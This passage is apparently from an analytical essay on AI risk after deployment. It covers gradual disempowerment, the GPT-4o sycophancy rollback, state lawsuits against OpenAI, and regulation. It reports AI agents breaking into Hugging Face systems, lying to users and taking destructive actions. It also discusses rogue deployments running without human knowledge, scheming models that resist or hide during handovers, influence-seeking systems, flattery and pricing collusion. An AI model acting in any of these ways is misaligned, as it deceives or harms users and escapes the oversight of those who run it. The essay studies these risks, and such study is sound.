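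Incident reports are better for sudden, visible failures. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, exposed a way for agents to cooperate that OpenAI had not planned for. Reports are little help in estimating how often failures occur unless someone also counts the uses that went well. They also miss harms that nobody notices, such as a person paying £56 for a kettle that would otherwise have cost £50.

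McDermid and colleagues discuss a Google DeepMind framework that would keep the number of incidents below a set limit. For very severe harms, any limit above zero seems too high, so they suggest counting how often a safeguard had to intervene. This is a good idea because near misses are more common than disasters and so provide evidence sooner. The marketplace could hold any price rise above 10 per cent until a person approves it, and count these holds. The count would still miss a hundred sellers who each raised their prices by 1 per cent a month.

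### Harms that appear only after wide adoption

Some harms occur only on a large scale. Suppose a public office can read 500 comments a day and normally receives 400, until AI raises the number to 2,000. If the number of extra comments is proportional to the number of AI users, a pilot with 5 per cent of those users adds only 80 comments a day. The staff can still read all 480, so the pilot looks safe.

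The pilot can still reveal the risk if someone records the number of comments. Each percentage point of adoption adds 16 comments a day, so the office will reach its limit at 6.25 per cent adoption. Anyone who recorded only backlogs would have missed this, but to know to record comments, they would have had to think of this harm in advance.

One answer is to make every release reversible. This works well when a harm appears quickly and stops once the model is withdrawn, as when OpenAI withdrew the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. It works less well when the harm persists. If the developer withdraws the model after 60 days, the office still has its backlog of 90,000 comments. With 400 new comments arriving each day, the staff can clear only 100 old ones a day, so they need 900 days to catch up. Doctors who have lost a skill also won't regain it as soon as the software is withdrawn.

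Limits on scale can prevent such a backlog if somebody knows roughly where the threshold is. A limit of 5 per cent would protect the office from one developer, but not from ten developers who each stay below it, so a regulator or the office itself would have to set a combined limit. Partial adoption isn't always safer than full adoption. Bichler and colleagues' agents with summarised histories drove prices down when they competed only with each other. In some mixed markets, however, an agent with a detailed price history kept its price high and an agent with summaries learned to charge slightly less, so both prices could stay above cost.

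The third answer is to make the surrounding institutions more resilient. McDermid and colleagues mention Safety-II, a school of safety engineering which holds that complex systems stay safe largely because people adapt to events that nobody predicted. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes institutions for the agents themselves, with monitoring, rewards and penalties that make good behaviour the option that benefits them most.

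Evidence that enforcing rules reduces harmful coordination is mixed so far. Riemer and colleagues used a language model to fine pricing agents for collusion, but the average price fell only from 1.67 to 1.64, still well above the competitive price of 1.47. The same model imposed the fines and set the prices, so one possible explanation is that a shared flaw affected both roles. *Agentic Microphysics* cites more encouraging work in which externally enforced rules reduced harmful coordination after instructions alone had failed.

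Resilience has a big advantage over the other two answers because it doesn't depend on knowing which model will cause trouble. An office that can bring in temporary readers will cope better with a flood of comments from any source, including a model that nobody tested. But the office has to pay for that capacity in advance, while the developers whose models produce the comments may pay nothing.

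## Gradual loss of human influence: does it require misaligned models?

Resilient institutions protect people only while they have a reason to. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could slowly remove that reason, and that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any model trying to take it. If they are right, both inferences fail, because this could happen even if every model had good goals and passed its tests.

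### The argument, claim by claim

Kulveit and colleagues make six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems useful partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
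4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can spread to the rest.
6. If they all drift the same way, people could end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP and pay for labour about 60 per cent, so companies need people as customers and workers. Governments need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Harmful cultural beliefs have also been limited, because those that ruined a community tended to disappear with it. AI systems could remove that limit by keeping such an ideology alive.

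The third claim could come true without anyone becoming poorer. Suppose a country has a national income of 100, of which 60 is wages, and its government taxes all income at 30 per cent. Wages provide 18 of the government's 30 in revenue. If AI then multiplies the income from capital until national income reaches 600, while wages stay at 60, wages provide 18 of 180. The workers' share of revenue has fallen from 60 to 10 per cent, and a strike is much less of a threat. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of change relative disempowerment.

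The best evidence that people can lose influence over their government without misaligned models comes from states that live on oil or similar income. These states hardly need to tax their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. The effect isn't inevitable, since Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one.

The fifth claim explains why obvious remedies might fail. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on the government instead of the labour market, but the government no longer depends on them.

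None of the six claims is about a model's goals. Kulveit and colleagues say that humans can gradually lose influence even if every AI system successfully follows the goals it has been given, because companies, states and individuals have their own reasons to hand work over to AI. They also use "alignment" to mean how well any system, including an economy, gives people what they want. An economy could therefore be misaligned in their sense even if it ran entirely on models that never knowingly went against their users.

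The sixth claim needs more support than the others. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that each step towards such an outcome needs its own argument. They point out that people who delegate decisions to AI are not yet disempowered as long as they can still replace the systems or change the arrangement. In the example above, the workers have lost leverage but can still vote. Kulveit and colleagues give plausible reasons why votes might come to matter less, but even that would be far from an irreversible loss of influence.

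### Lost influence is not a sign of scheming

Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways to measure the loss of human influence, including AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. If all three rose for ten years, many people would suspect that the models had been gathering power.

Obedient models would produce the same figures, because managers would hand over decisions to save time and money. The figures therefore provide almost no evidence about the models' goals. They don't rule out scheming either, since a scheming model might also begin by making itself useful.

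It would be just as hard to infer a model's goals from politics. AI companies already push against some regulation to protect future profits, and some people who have close relationships with chatbots try to reduce the stigma around such relationships. Both efforts increase the influence of AI, but the motives come from companies and people.

### The case that aligned models would prevent it

It is also a mistake to think that aligned models would rule out such a loss, though there is a serious argument for that view. The researcher Tom Davidson makes it in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of notes he calls very rough. He first argues that if AI does all the work, wages disappear, but income from capital still goes to its human owners, and AI systems can invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages too, competition between copies might push those wages down to the cost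 of running them, and governments could tax anything above that. People with money would then decide which films, ideas and AI companions succeed.

If the people in charge began to lose control anyway, they would have truthful advisers, more capable than any human, to tell them. Davidson asks why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would compete so hard that they all lost power, when they could see it coming and had AI to help them negotiate. Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, made a similar argument in 2021 about an earlier scenario. Powerful governments regulate companies and invade small countries over much less than human extinction, and they have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If their own AI systems warned them that everyone was about to die, they would have the motive and the power to stop it.

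In an objection to *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter asks what would stop a politician from winning an election by campaigning against the whole process.

Davidson thinks all humans could lose power even if AI is aligned, but he guesses that this is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He also accepts that markets and competition could disempower most people while a small elite keeps control, even if nobody in the elite sets out to seize power. So Davidson and Kulveit agree that most people could lose their influence without misaligned models. They disagree about whether the last few hundred people would lose theirs too, which matters a lot for humanity's survival but may matter little to everyone else.

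Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. In a comment on Davidson's post, Kulveit says that the argument works for models that do what their developer wants and settle conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't terrible. He agrees that it fails if "aligned" means that models carry out what humanity as a whole would want after much more thought. Models aligned in this second sense would prevent the loss almost by definition, but a developer can't establish that kind of alignment by checking that a model follows instructions.

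### Why good advice might not be enough

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz (2025) tries calling the gradual loss of human influence the "Phase 2" problem, because it comes after people have solved alignment and prevented catastrophic misuse. There are three main reasons to think honest and helpful models might not solve it.

**Competition.** Two rival companies use AI systems that regularly pause so that directors can check their decisions. If both keep the checks, each earns 10 a year. If only one drops them, it earns 14 and the other earns 2. If both drop them, each earns 6. A truthful adviser would tell each board that it will earn more without the checks whatever its rival does, but that both companies will earn less if both drop them than if both keep them. Both boards would then understand the problem, but each would still have the same incentive to drop the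 checks.

Davidson replies that the same companies and states deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation possible. Each board could promise to keep the checks for as long as the other does. A board that cheats gains 4 a year until its rival notices, then loses 4 a year compared with keeping the promise. Cheating doesn't pay if the board values money that arrives when the rival notices at least half as much as money today. The promise holds for a board that values each year's profit 10 per cent less than the previous year's if the rival would notice within about six and a half years. The rival must notice within one year if the board is impatient and values each year's profit at half the previous year's.

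So AI could help a great deal by exposing cheats quickly, but Davidson also describes how this might fail. To verify that a rival's AI will keep a commitment, a country's own AI might need to inspect all its code and training data, and the rival may refuse for fear of giving away secrets. In a comment on Mowshowitz's post, one of the paper's authors wonders whether very clever diplomats would end an arms race or find new ways to prolong it, for instance by racing to make threats they can't take back. The author isn't certain, and says the dispute depends on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. This is a useful framing because researchers can at least study the question in negotiations between AI agents.

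When people's interests conflict, a model can serve its user very well at other people's expense. Korinek and Balwit make this point by distinguishing direct alignment from social alignment. For example, a company that earns its revenue from clicks will ask for clickbait, and a perfectly obedient model will write it.

Commercial and political pressure may also make AI advisers less truthful. Davidson tries to make the argument work for a world with aligned AI by imagining customers who prefer AI that flatters them, states that want AI to justify their policies, and developers who stop selling truthful AI because it makes them look bad. In that case nobody is warned, even though developers know how to build a model that would warn people. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected. He still doubts that it is a large risk, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check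 it, and the developers' own staff would want the truth. But the staff would also have to act on it, and political leaders have often ignored good advisers.

**Institutions that no longer need people.** Kulveit expects a government's AI systems to serve the government as an institution, not the person nominally in charge. Britain's tax authority collects money in the name of His Majesty, who has almost no say in how much it collects or where the money goes. If the US government's AI systems served the state in this way, officials might just sign what the systems gave them, but systems that served the president personally would put the country on its way to a dictatorship.

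Davidson asks why officials wouldn't notice and change the systems' goals. Another commenter objects that English kings lost their power through open conflict rather than gradual change, since Charles I was executed and a revolt removed James II. Both objections are reasonable, but they assume that officials can still change the systems and that citizens can still rebel. Automated police and armies would make rebellion much harder, and they would have no soldiers who might refuse to fire.

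Owning capital may not protect people either. A commenter replying on Kulveit's behalf points out that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. In an economy without wages, everyone is in the pensioner's position, and their property is safe only if a state that doesn't need them keeps protecting it.

### What earlier scenarios assumed about goals

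The AI researchers Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch had already described catastrophes without a single hostile AI. Their scenarios look similar from the outside, but their assumptions about the models are quite different.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a failure in two parts. In the first, people train AI to pursue whatever is easy to measure. Police systems reduce reported crime, eventually by suppressing complaints, and AI advisers manipulate investors into believing they are changing the world. In the second, training produces some systems that seek influence and behave well because good behaviour earns them more of it. These systems stop cooperating once society is too dependent on automation to recover from a widespread failure. Christiano presents both parts as what happens if researchers fail to solve "intent alignment", which means getting AI to try to do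 what its operators want.

In his later *Another (Outer) Alignment Failure Story* (2021), every system tries to produce results that people will judge to be good in hindsight. After a financial adviser puts a client's money into a fraud, developers penalise any fraud that later comes to light, and add more cameras and audits. In the end, the machines take over the cameras and data centres, and the reports stay perfect. Christiano regards every machine in the story as misaligned, as they are by the definition used here, because each could easily tell that its operators would not want some of the things it does.

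Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, attributes the loss of human influence to competition between companies. They automate their management to keep up with rivals, begin to trade mostly with one another, and eventually use up resources that people need to live. Critch tells three versions of this story, all with the same ending. Management is automated before engineering in the first and after it in the second, and in the third the banks adapt instead of being bypassed. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which will probably get there even if one person wanders off or someone else takes the lead.

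The comparison makes the idea clear, but the three stories aren't evidence for it, because Critch wrote all three endings.

| Scenario | What the models aim at | Would aligning each model prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2019, first part | Targets that are easy to measure | Yes, according to Christiano |
| Christiano, 2019, second part | Influence | Yes, according to Christiano |
| Christiano, 2021 | Results that look good in hindsight | Yes, according to Christiano |
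| Critch, 2021 | Roughly, more production | Disputed |
| Kulveit and colleagues, 2025 | Whatever their operators ask | No, according to the paper |

Christiano objected that the companies Critch describes must contain misaligned models, because an aligned AI chief executive would meet with its board and explain what was going wrong. Critch answered that the board might have cancelled those meetings. In his example, the AI warns that without them its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead because rival companies are faster. Christiano still calls such a system misaligned if it drifts ever further from what the board really wants. On the definition used here, it isn't misaligned if it gave an honest warning and then did as it was told, but it would be if it refused to return the company's money when the board asked.

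Christiano also doubts that owners who care about people would quickly lose out to competitors. Suppose one owner invests 95 per cent of her income and spends the rest on people, while everyone else invests 99 per cent. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share invested, hers will have grown about 6,900-fold by the time theirs has grown 10,000-fold, so she will have lost less than a third of her share of the economy. This is a strong argument against the view that competition makes caring for people unaffordable. It is weaker where a small lead decides the outcome, as it might in a war.

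### What if people fight back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for a different reason. He thinks a society is unlikely to slide towards catastrophe without much opposition, as these scenarios describe, whatever the models are like. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down.

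Jedlička wants such scenarios to include specific social mechanisms: movements form against a technology and others form to defend it, countries adopt it at different speeds, and some people grow attached to AI while others resist because they feel pushed. Beliefs about AI can also have effects whether or not they are true, just as a rumour can ruin a healthy bank if enough customers withdraw their money. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect very advanced AI, possibly before such AI exists.

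The criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, taxes on AI and cultural norms against handing over too much control, and they worry that countries that adopt these measures will fall behind those that don't. But they say much less about how strikes, new parties or open conflict could change what happens. Jedlička is right that a smooth decline is only one possibility.

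Opposition could also make things worse. A government that feared unrest might automate its police sooner, and a country that feared a rival might automate its army. Jedlička's mechanisms therefore make the future harder to predict, but they don't show that people would keep their influence.

### Telling structure from goals

Critch's idea that the outcome doesn't depend on which agents take part suggests a real test, which is to change the models and see whether the trend continues. Suppose researchers record how often a person approves large purchases in hundreds of companies. Some companies face strong competition and others weak, and they use models from two developers, A and B. These invented figures show what three explanations would predict:

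| Purchases that a person approves | Competition is the cause | Model A's goals are the cause | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, strong competition | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Model A, weak competition | 80% | 20% | 75% |
| Model B, strong competition | 20% | 80% | 70% |
| Model B, weak competition | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Someone who looked only at the first row couldn't tell the three explanations apart. The comparison is imperfect because companies choose their models, and those in a hurry might choose A. It would also miss a bad goal that both models learned from similar training.

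Records of who made the decisions would help distinguish structural causes from a model's misaligned goals. If directors removed the checks themselves after their AI system had warned them of the risks, the cause is mostly structural. If the system hid the risks or exaggerated the savings, its goals become a much better explanation.

A model's goals may be easiest to infer when people try to take back control. An obedient model will hand over its passwords and explain its work, even if the company then loses customers to faster rivals. A model that wants to keep its influence might delay, hide accounts or make itself difficult to replace. Investigators could stage such handovers, although a model that recognised the test might cooperate and resist only when the handover was real.

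The two causes can also work together. In the version of the scenario that Davidson finds most plausible, AI systems don't seek power but are slightly misaligned, and competition leads people to rely on them anyway. Each system gives its owner a small advantage but uses most of the resources for something worthless. One of Davidson's co-authors expects safe models to perform much worse than unsafe ones. Companies might then know how to align a model but not do it, because they would fall too far behind their rivals. Better alignment methods would help in that case if they narrowed the performance gap enough, and so would an agreement that stopped rivals from using unsafe models.

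A structural loss of influence also makes bad goals more dangerous. A commenter on Davidson's post points out that even terrible governments have mostly not killed or starved a large fraction of their citizens, partly because they needed people to work. A misaligned model running an economy that depends on human labour has the same reason to keep people alive, but it loses that reason once machines can do all the work.

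## Release decisions, lawsuits and regulation

Companies decide whether to release a model largely based on tests of it. This makes sense if safety is a property of the model itself, but two computer scientists said in March 2024 that it is not.

### Is safety a property of a model?

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal's email tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary deadline reminder. The harm comes from the linked page, which the model can't access, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write all emails. Similarly, someone spreading disinformation can ask a model for accurate summaries of real news and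 add misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model. Email scanners can block a harmful link whoever wrote the message, and a company that hosts a model can examine hundreds of requests from one account together. Tests before release would mainly give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They want outsiders to lead these tests, because a developer has little reason to discover a danger that it can't remove by changing the model.

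Their argument is narrower than their title, since it mostly concerns misuse and they say it applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They also accept that a model should refuse to produce some material whatever the context, such as sexual images of children. They originally put intimate images made without someone's consent in the same category, but changed their minds when a reader pointed out that a model can't know whether the person consented. They still think it worthwhile for developers to make models refuse to produce any nude images.

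The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied in his newsletter *Jural Networks* in May 2024 that safety is sometimes a model property, in the sense that changing the model is sometimes a good way to improve safety. He thinks finding the best place to intervene takes careful judgement, and that blanket rules don't help.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with O'Keefe partly because they mostly ask whether anyone can judge safety from the model alone, while he asks whether changing the model is a good way to reduce a risk. Both can be right. In the case of the nude images, the model can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but changing it still prevents harm.

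Later events partly support each side. The flood of AI-written comments on US regulations fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because a comment can be harmless alone and still help to overwhelm an office. The Hugging Face break-in fits less well, because their argument depends on the model lacking the information it needs to decide correctly, and the agents in that case realised that the attack was unethical. Better training could have helped there, but so could a different setting, such as ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

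### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 is a good test of this dispute because the company published a detailed account of its mistake. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that flattered users and also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, noticed a problem by Sunday and changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

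OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding answers that score well on several signals, such as correctness and safety. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The mistake was to judge the whole by its parts, though here the parts were changes to one model's training rather than copies of a model in use.

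Before release, the model generally did well in tests of its behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. The company released the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

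The tests missed a trait of the model, its tendency to flatter users. Restoring an earlier version in the same product gave users more balanced answers. The flattery appeared in single conversations, so a tester could have measured it with one copy by describing a foolish plan and recording whether the model praised it. The inference from clean tests failed before the step of generalizing from one copy to many, because the testers had not looked for a harm that mattered.

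The trial with real users didn't help, because it measured which version they preferred, and they liked being flattered. A much larger trial would only have measured that preference more precisely. If users prefer a new version in 55 per cent of 1,000 comparisons, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. With 100,000 comparisons, it would be about 0.3 points.

Mass use made the mistake more serious. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default personality could suit them all. In the same statement, which Willison (2025) quotes in *30th April 2025*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not enough on how people's use changes over time. But a tester could study that change by following individual users for three months. OpenAI also said that people were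 using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and a test of the model alone would miss that change in use.

An error of level would require a harm that no single conversation contains, such as the society-wide hardening of beliefs that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues fear. OpenAI's account includes no measurement of such hardening, and releasing the update was wrong even if beliefs never hardened.

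### What the states allege

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the suits share the same counsel and contain large identical passages. The suits are therefore closer to a single argument than to eight independent findings.

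The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and imitate human emotion so that people would trust it and keep using it. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents or friends.

Other allegations are about the company, mainly that OpenAI called its products safe without good grounds. The states also accuse it of testing too little, collecting children's data without proper consent, and breaking a promise to use more of its computing power for safety research.

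They list harms including encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice, delusions and bad tax advice. They also cite agents that broke into other companies' systems and lied to users. Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of such agents.

These allegations need different kinds of evidence. Anyone with access to the right version of ChatGPT can test whether it flatters people. Evidence of what the company knew is in its documents and its employees' memories. It is harder to show that ChatGPT caused a particular death. The states say it has nearly half of the American chatbot market, so many people who come to harm will have used it whether or not it contributed. To show that it contributed to a death, lawyers would need to examine the person's conversations with it and what else was happening in their life.

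The states also infer a goal from harm, but they attribute the goal to the company instead of the model. Bernard and Hendrix write that the states treat ChatGPT's sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was working to manipulate users and make them dependent. PPC Land, reporting on a similar suit that Florida filed in June 2026, calls the sycophancy a designed feature. OpenAI says it chose to reward users' approval and failed to foresee the result. Either explanation makes a flattering product likely, so the flattery alone does little to distinguish them. But a court can order a company to hand over its emails, which are much better evidence of its motives.

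### Why liability doesn't require a bad goal

Florida's suit shows how little the law needs to know about a model's goals. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) lists claims of product liability, negligence, and deceptive and unfair trade practices. The privacy group EPIC adds that Florida wants the court to declare the sale and promotion of ChatGPT a public nuisance. The details vary by state, but these claims roughly require the following:

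| Claim | What the state has to show |
|---|---|
| Product liability | A defect in the product, or a missing warning, caused harm |
| Negligence | The company didn't take reasonable care to prevent a foreseeable harm |
| Deceptive practices | The company's statements were likely to mislead consumers |
| Public nuisance | The company unreasonably interfered with something the public shares, such as its safety |

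A state could win on any of these claims without showing what ChatGPT was trying to do, just as a carmaker can be liable for faulty brakes even though brakes have no goals. A deceptive-practices claim may not even depend much on how the model works, as long as the company said something misleading about it.

*OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, from The Innovation Attorney, explains how the GPT-4o episode might count as an unfair practice, on the theory that a company designed a product to maximise approval at the expense of accuracy, knew about the conflict and didn't test the product properly. OpenAI's account supports the claim about testing fairly well. It only partly supports the claim about knowledge, because the company had discussed the risk of sycophancy but said it misread the evidence about this update.

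In August 2026, the Attorneys General of 15 states wrote to OpenAI about its "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe, without needing to decide which it was. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from November 2026, dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. California calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

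California also says that OpenAI's models often take destructive and deceptive actions to complete their tasks. This claim is consistent with California's rejection of the "rogue" explanation, because the more OpenAI knew about these tendencies, the more easily it could have foreseen the attack. Evidence that a model is misaligned can therefore strengthen the case against its developer.

If a court finds that OpenAI was negligent, that finding will be about OpenAI's conduct. Anyone who cites the verdict as proof that the model had a bad goal will again be inferring a goal from a harm, and using the court's authority to support that inference.

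A model's goals matter more when a court chooses a remedy. The eight states want orders changing how ChatGPT works, as well as penalties and damages. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some of them also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless someone can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values. If a court accepted clean tests of a single model as that demonstration, the order would depend on the inference that a model with clean test results will be safe once deployed.

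### OpenAI's answer

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. The company says it wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". On the agents, Fortune reports that OpenAI says it is reviewing what it calls "misaligned models" and has found nothing close to the July incident.

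OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and Fortune notes that all the incidents in the suits may predate it. The states doubt that the current version is safer, and Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of its protections don't work as intended. Even if the protections worked perfectly, they would be a stronger defense against the allegations about the current design than against the allegation that OpenAI misled people earlier.

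The argument for industry-wide rules is stronger. If people prefer chatbots that flatter them, a court order against one company may send users to its competitors. But that argument is no defense against the claim that OpenAI's own statements were misleading.

In November 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX companies as well as OpenAI. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents that include a false report to the Philadelphia police and unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. If agents from several developers behave like this, one company's carelessness can't be the whole explanation. The developers might all be under the same pressure to move quickly, or they might all train their models in ways that produce the same fault, but we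 can't tell which from a list of incidents.

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor thought that developers should bear some of the costs that harmful uses of AI impose on society, but that there was no legal way to make them. The suits will show whether existing law can partly do so. EPIC says that no law exempts AI.

### Rules for models, uses and companies

Lawsuits mostly come after the harm. Regulators who want to act earlier have to decide what their rules should apply to.

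The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has the abilities that create such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since August 2025, the developer of such a model has had to evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The model determines whether these duties apply, but the assessment must also cover risks from the model's use, so the Act doesn't simply assume that safety is a model property. But a developer knows much more about its model than about the thousands of products that other companies build with it.

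A separate part of the Act sets duties for particular uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, whichever model a company chooses. Such rules can take account of the context in which a model is used, but they miss uses that lawmakers didn't list, such as setting the price of a kettle.

In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. A Lawfare analysis in October described the overall result as licensing in practice. Early access could reveal a dangerous ability, such as skill at hacking, which is close to the early warning that Narayanan and Kapoor wanted. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information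 about the framework, so we can't say much about what else early access would detect.

METR has tried assessing companies instead. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and to private information about how they used and monitored those models, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. METR asked whether agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Opportunity depends on a company's safeguards, so the same model could have it at one company and not at another.

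METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them highly robust, and it expected their robustness to increase substantially within months. The Hugging Face incident in July was close to what METR had warned about, although OpenAI had launched those agents itself. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to discover that its own models were responsible. The delay was a failure of the company's monitoring, which no test of a model's answers would have revealed.

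The assessment was voluntary, and a company could leave without anyone being told. Companies could also redact private information, and METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR depends on good relations with the companies it assesses, which would be a serious weakness for a regulator, even if it isn't for a researcher.

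Here is what each approach would probably detect in three cases:

| | The flattering GPT-4o update | The Hugging Face break-in | Higher prices in the appliance market |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for models | Perhaps, if the developer tests for manipulation | Doubtful, since most of the agents used a model with no planned release | Unlikely |
| US access before release | Unlikely, since it was an update to an existing model | Unlikely, for the same reason as under the EU duties | Unlikely |
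| METR's assessment of companies | No, since it covers agents used inside companies | The general danger, but not this attack | No |
| State consumer protection law | Yes, after people complained | Yes, after the attack | Only if someone misled buyers |

OpenAI had expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance. A rule that applies only to new models would miss changes like this one, even though they can reach hundreds of millions of people within two days. None of the four approaches would cover the appliance prices unless somebody had also deceived the buyers. To notice them, someone has to monitor prices, as a competition authority might, and even full access to the model would not replace that monitoring.

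### What the wrong remedy costs

Suppose a regulator blames the pricing model for the higher appliance prices, but the cause is that every copy has access to its rivals' prices and can match any cut. The developer spends months retraining the model, which passes its tests again, and prices stay high. If the new version sets lower prices, sellers may switch to a competing agent that earns them more. Retraining can also introduce faults, as OpenAI found when it combined several apparent improvements to GPT-4o.

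If the model does have a goal of keeping prices high, but the regulator blames the market and hides rivals' prices from the agents, honest sellers lose useful information and the model may raise delivery fees instead. A bad incentive usually affects the people subject to it, but the model can also pursue its goal in other markets where the same weights are in use and nobody has changed the rules.

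The regulator can compare these costs without being sure of the cause. Let the high prices cost buyers £1 million a month. Retraining takes six months and hiding prices takes one. Only one remedy will work, and the regulator tries them one after the other. If p is the probability that the model is the cause, the expected cost in millions of pounds is:

- **Retraining first:** 6p + 7(1 − p) = 7 − p
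- **Hiding prices first:** 7p + (1 − p) = 1 + 6p

Hiding prices first takes less time on average whenever p, the probability that the model is to blame, is below 6/7, or about 86 per cent. Even a regulator who is 80 per cent sure that the model is to blame should therefore start by hiding prices, because that remedy is faster to try.

The answer changes if a bad goal would do more damage elsewhere. If the total harm were £5 million a month when the model is the cause, the costs would be 7 + 23p and 1 + 34p, and the regulator should retrain first if p exceeds about 55 per cent. Both calculations assume that the regulator will quickly see whether a remedy has worked and that hiding prices does no harm itself.

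Withdrawing a model can limit the damage while people look for the cause. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o before it fully understood what had gone wrong. But a withdrawal doesn't remove the incentives that produced the model. The Innovation Attorney reports that OpenAI retired several GPT-4o variants in February 2026, again because of sycophancy.

After the 2025 episode, OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when users like the model in trials. This could be enough if a badly chosen mix of training signals and a missing test caused the episode. If the states are right that OpenAI profits from making people dependent, it will face the same pressure with every new model, and its staff will have to resist it each time. The best evidence that they can would be OpenAI holding back a popular update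 because it failed the new tests.
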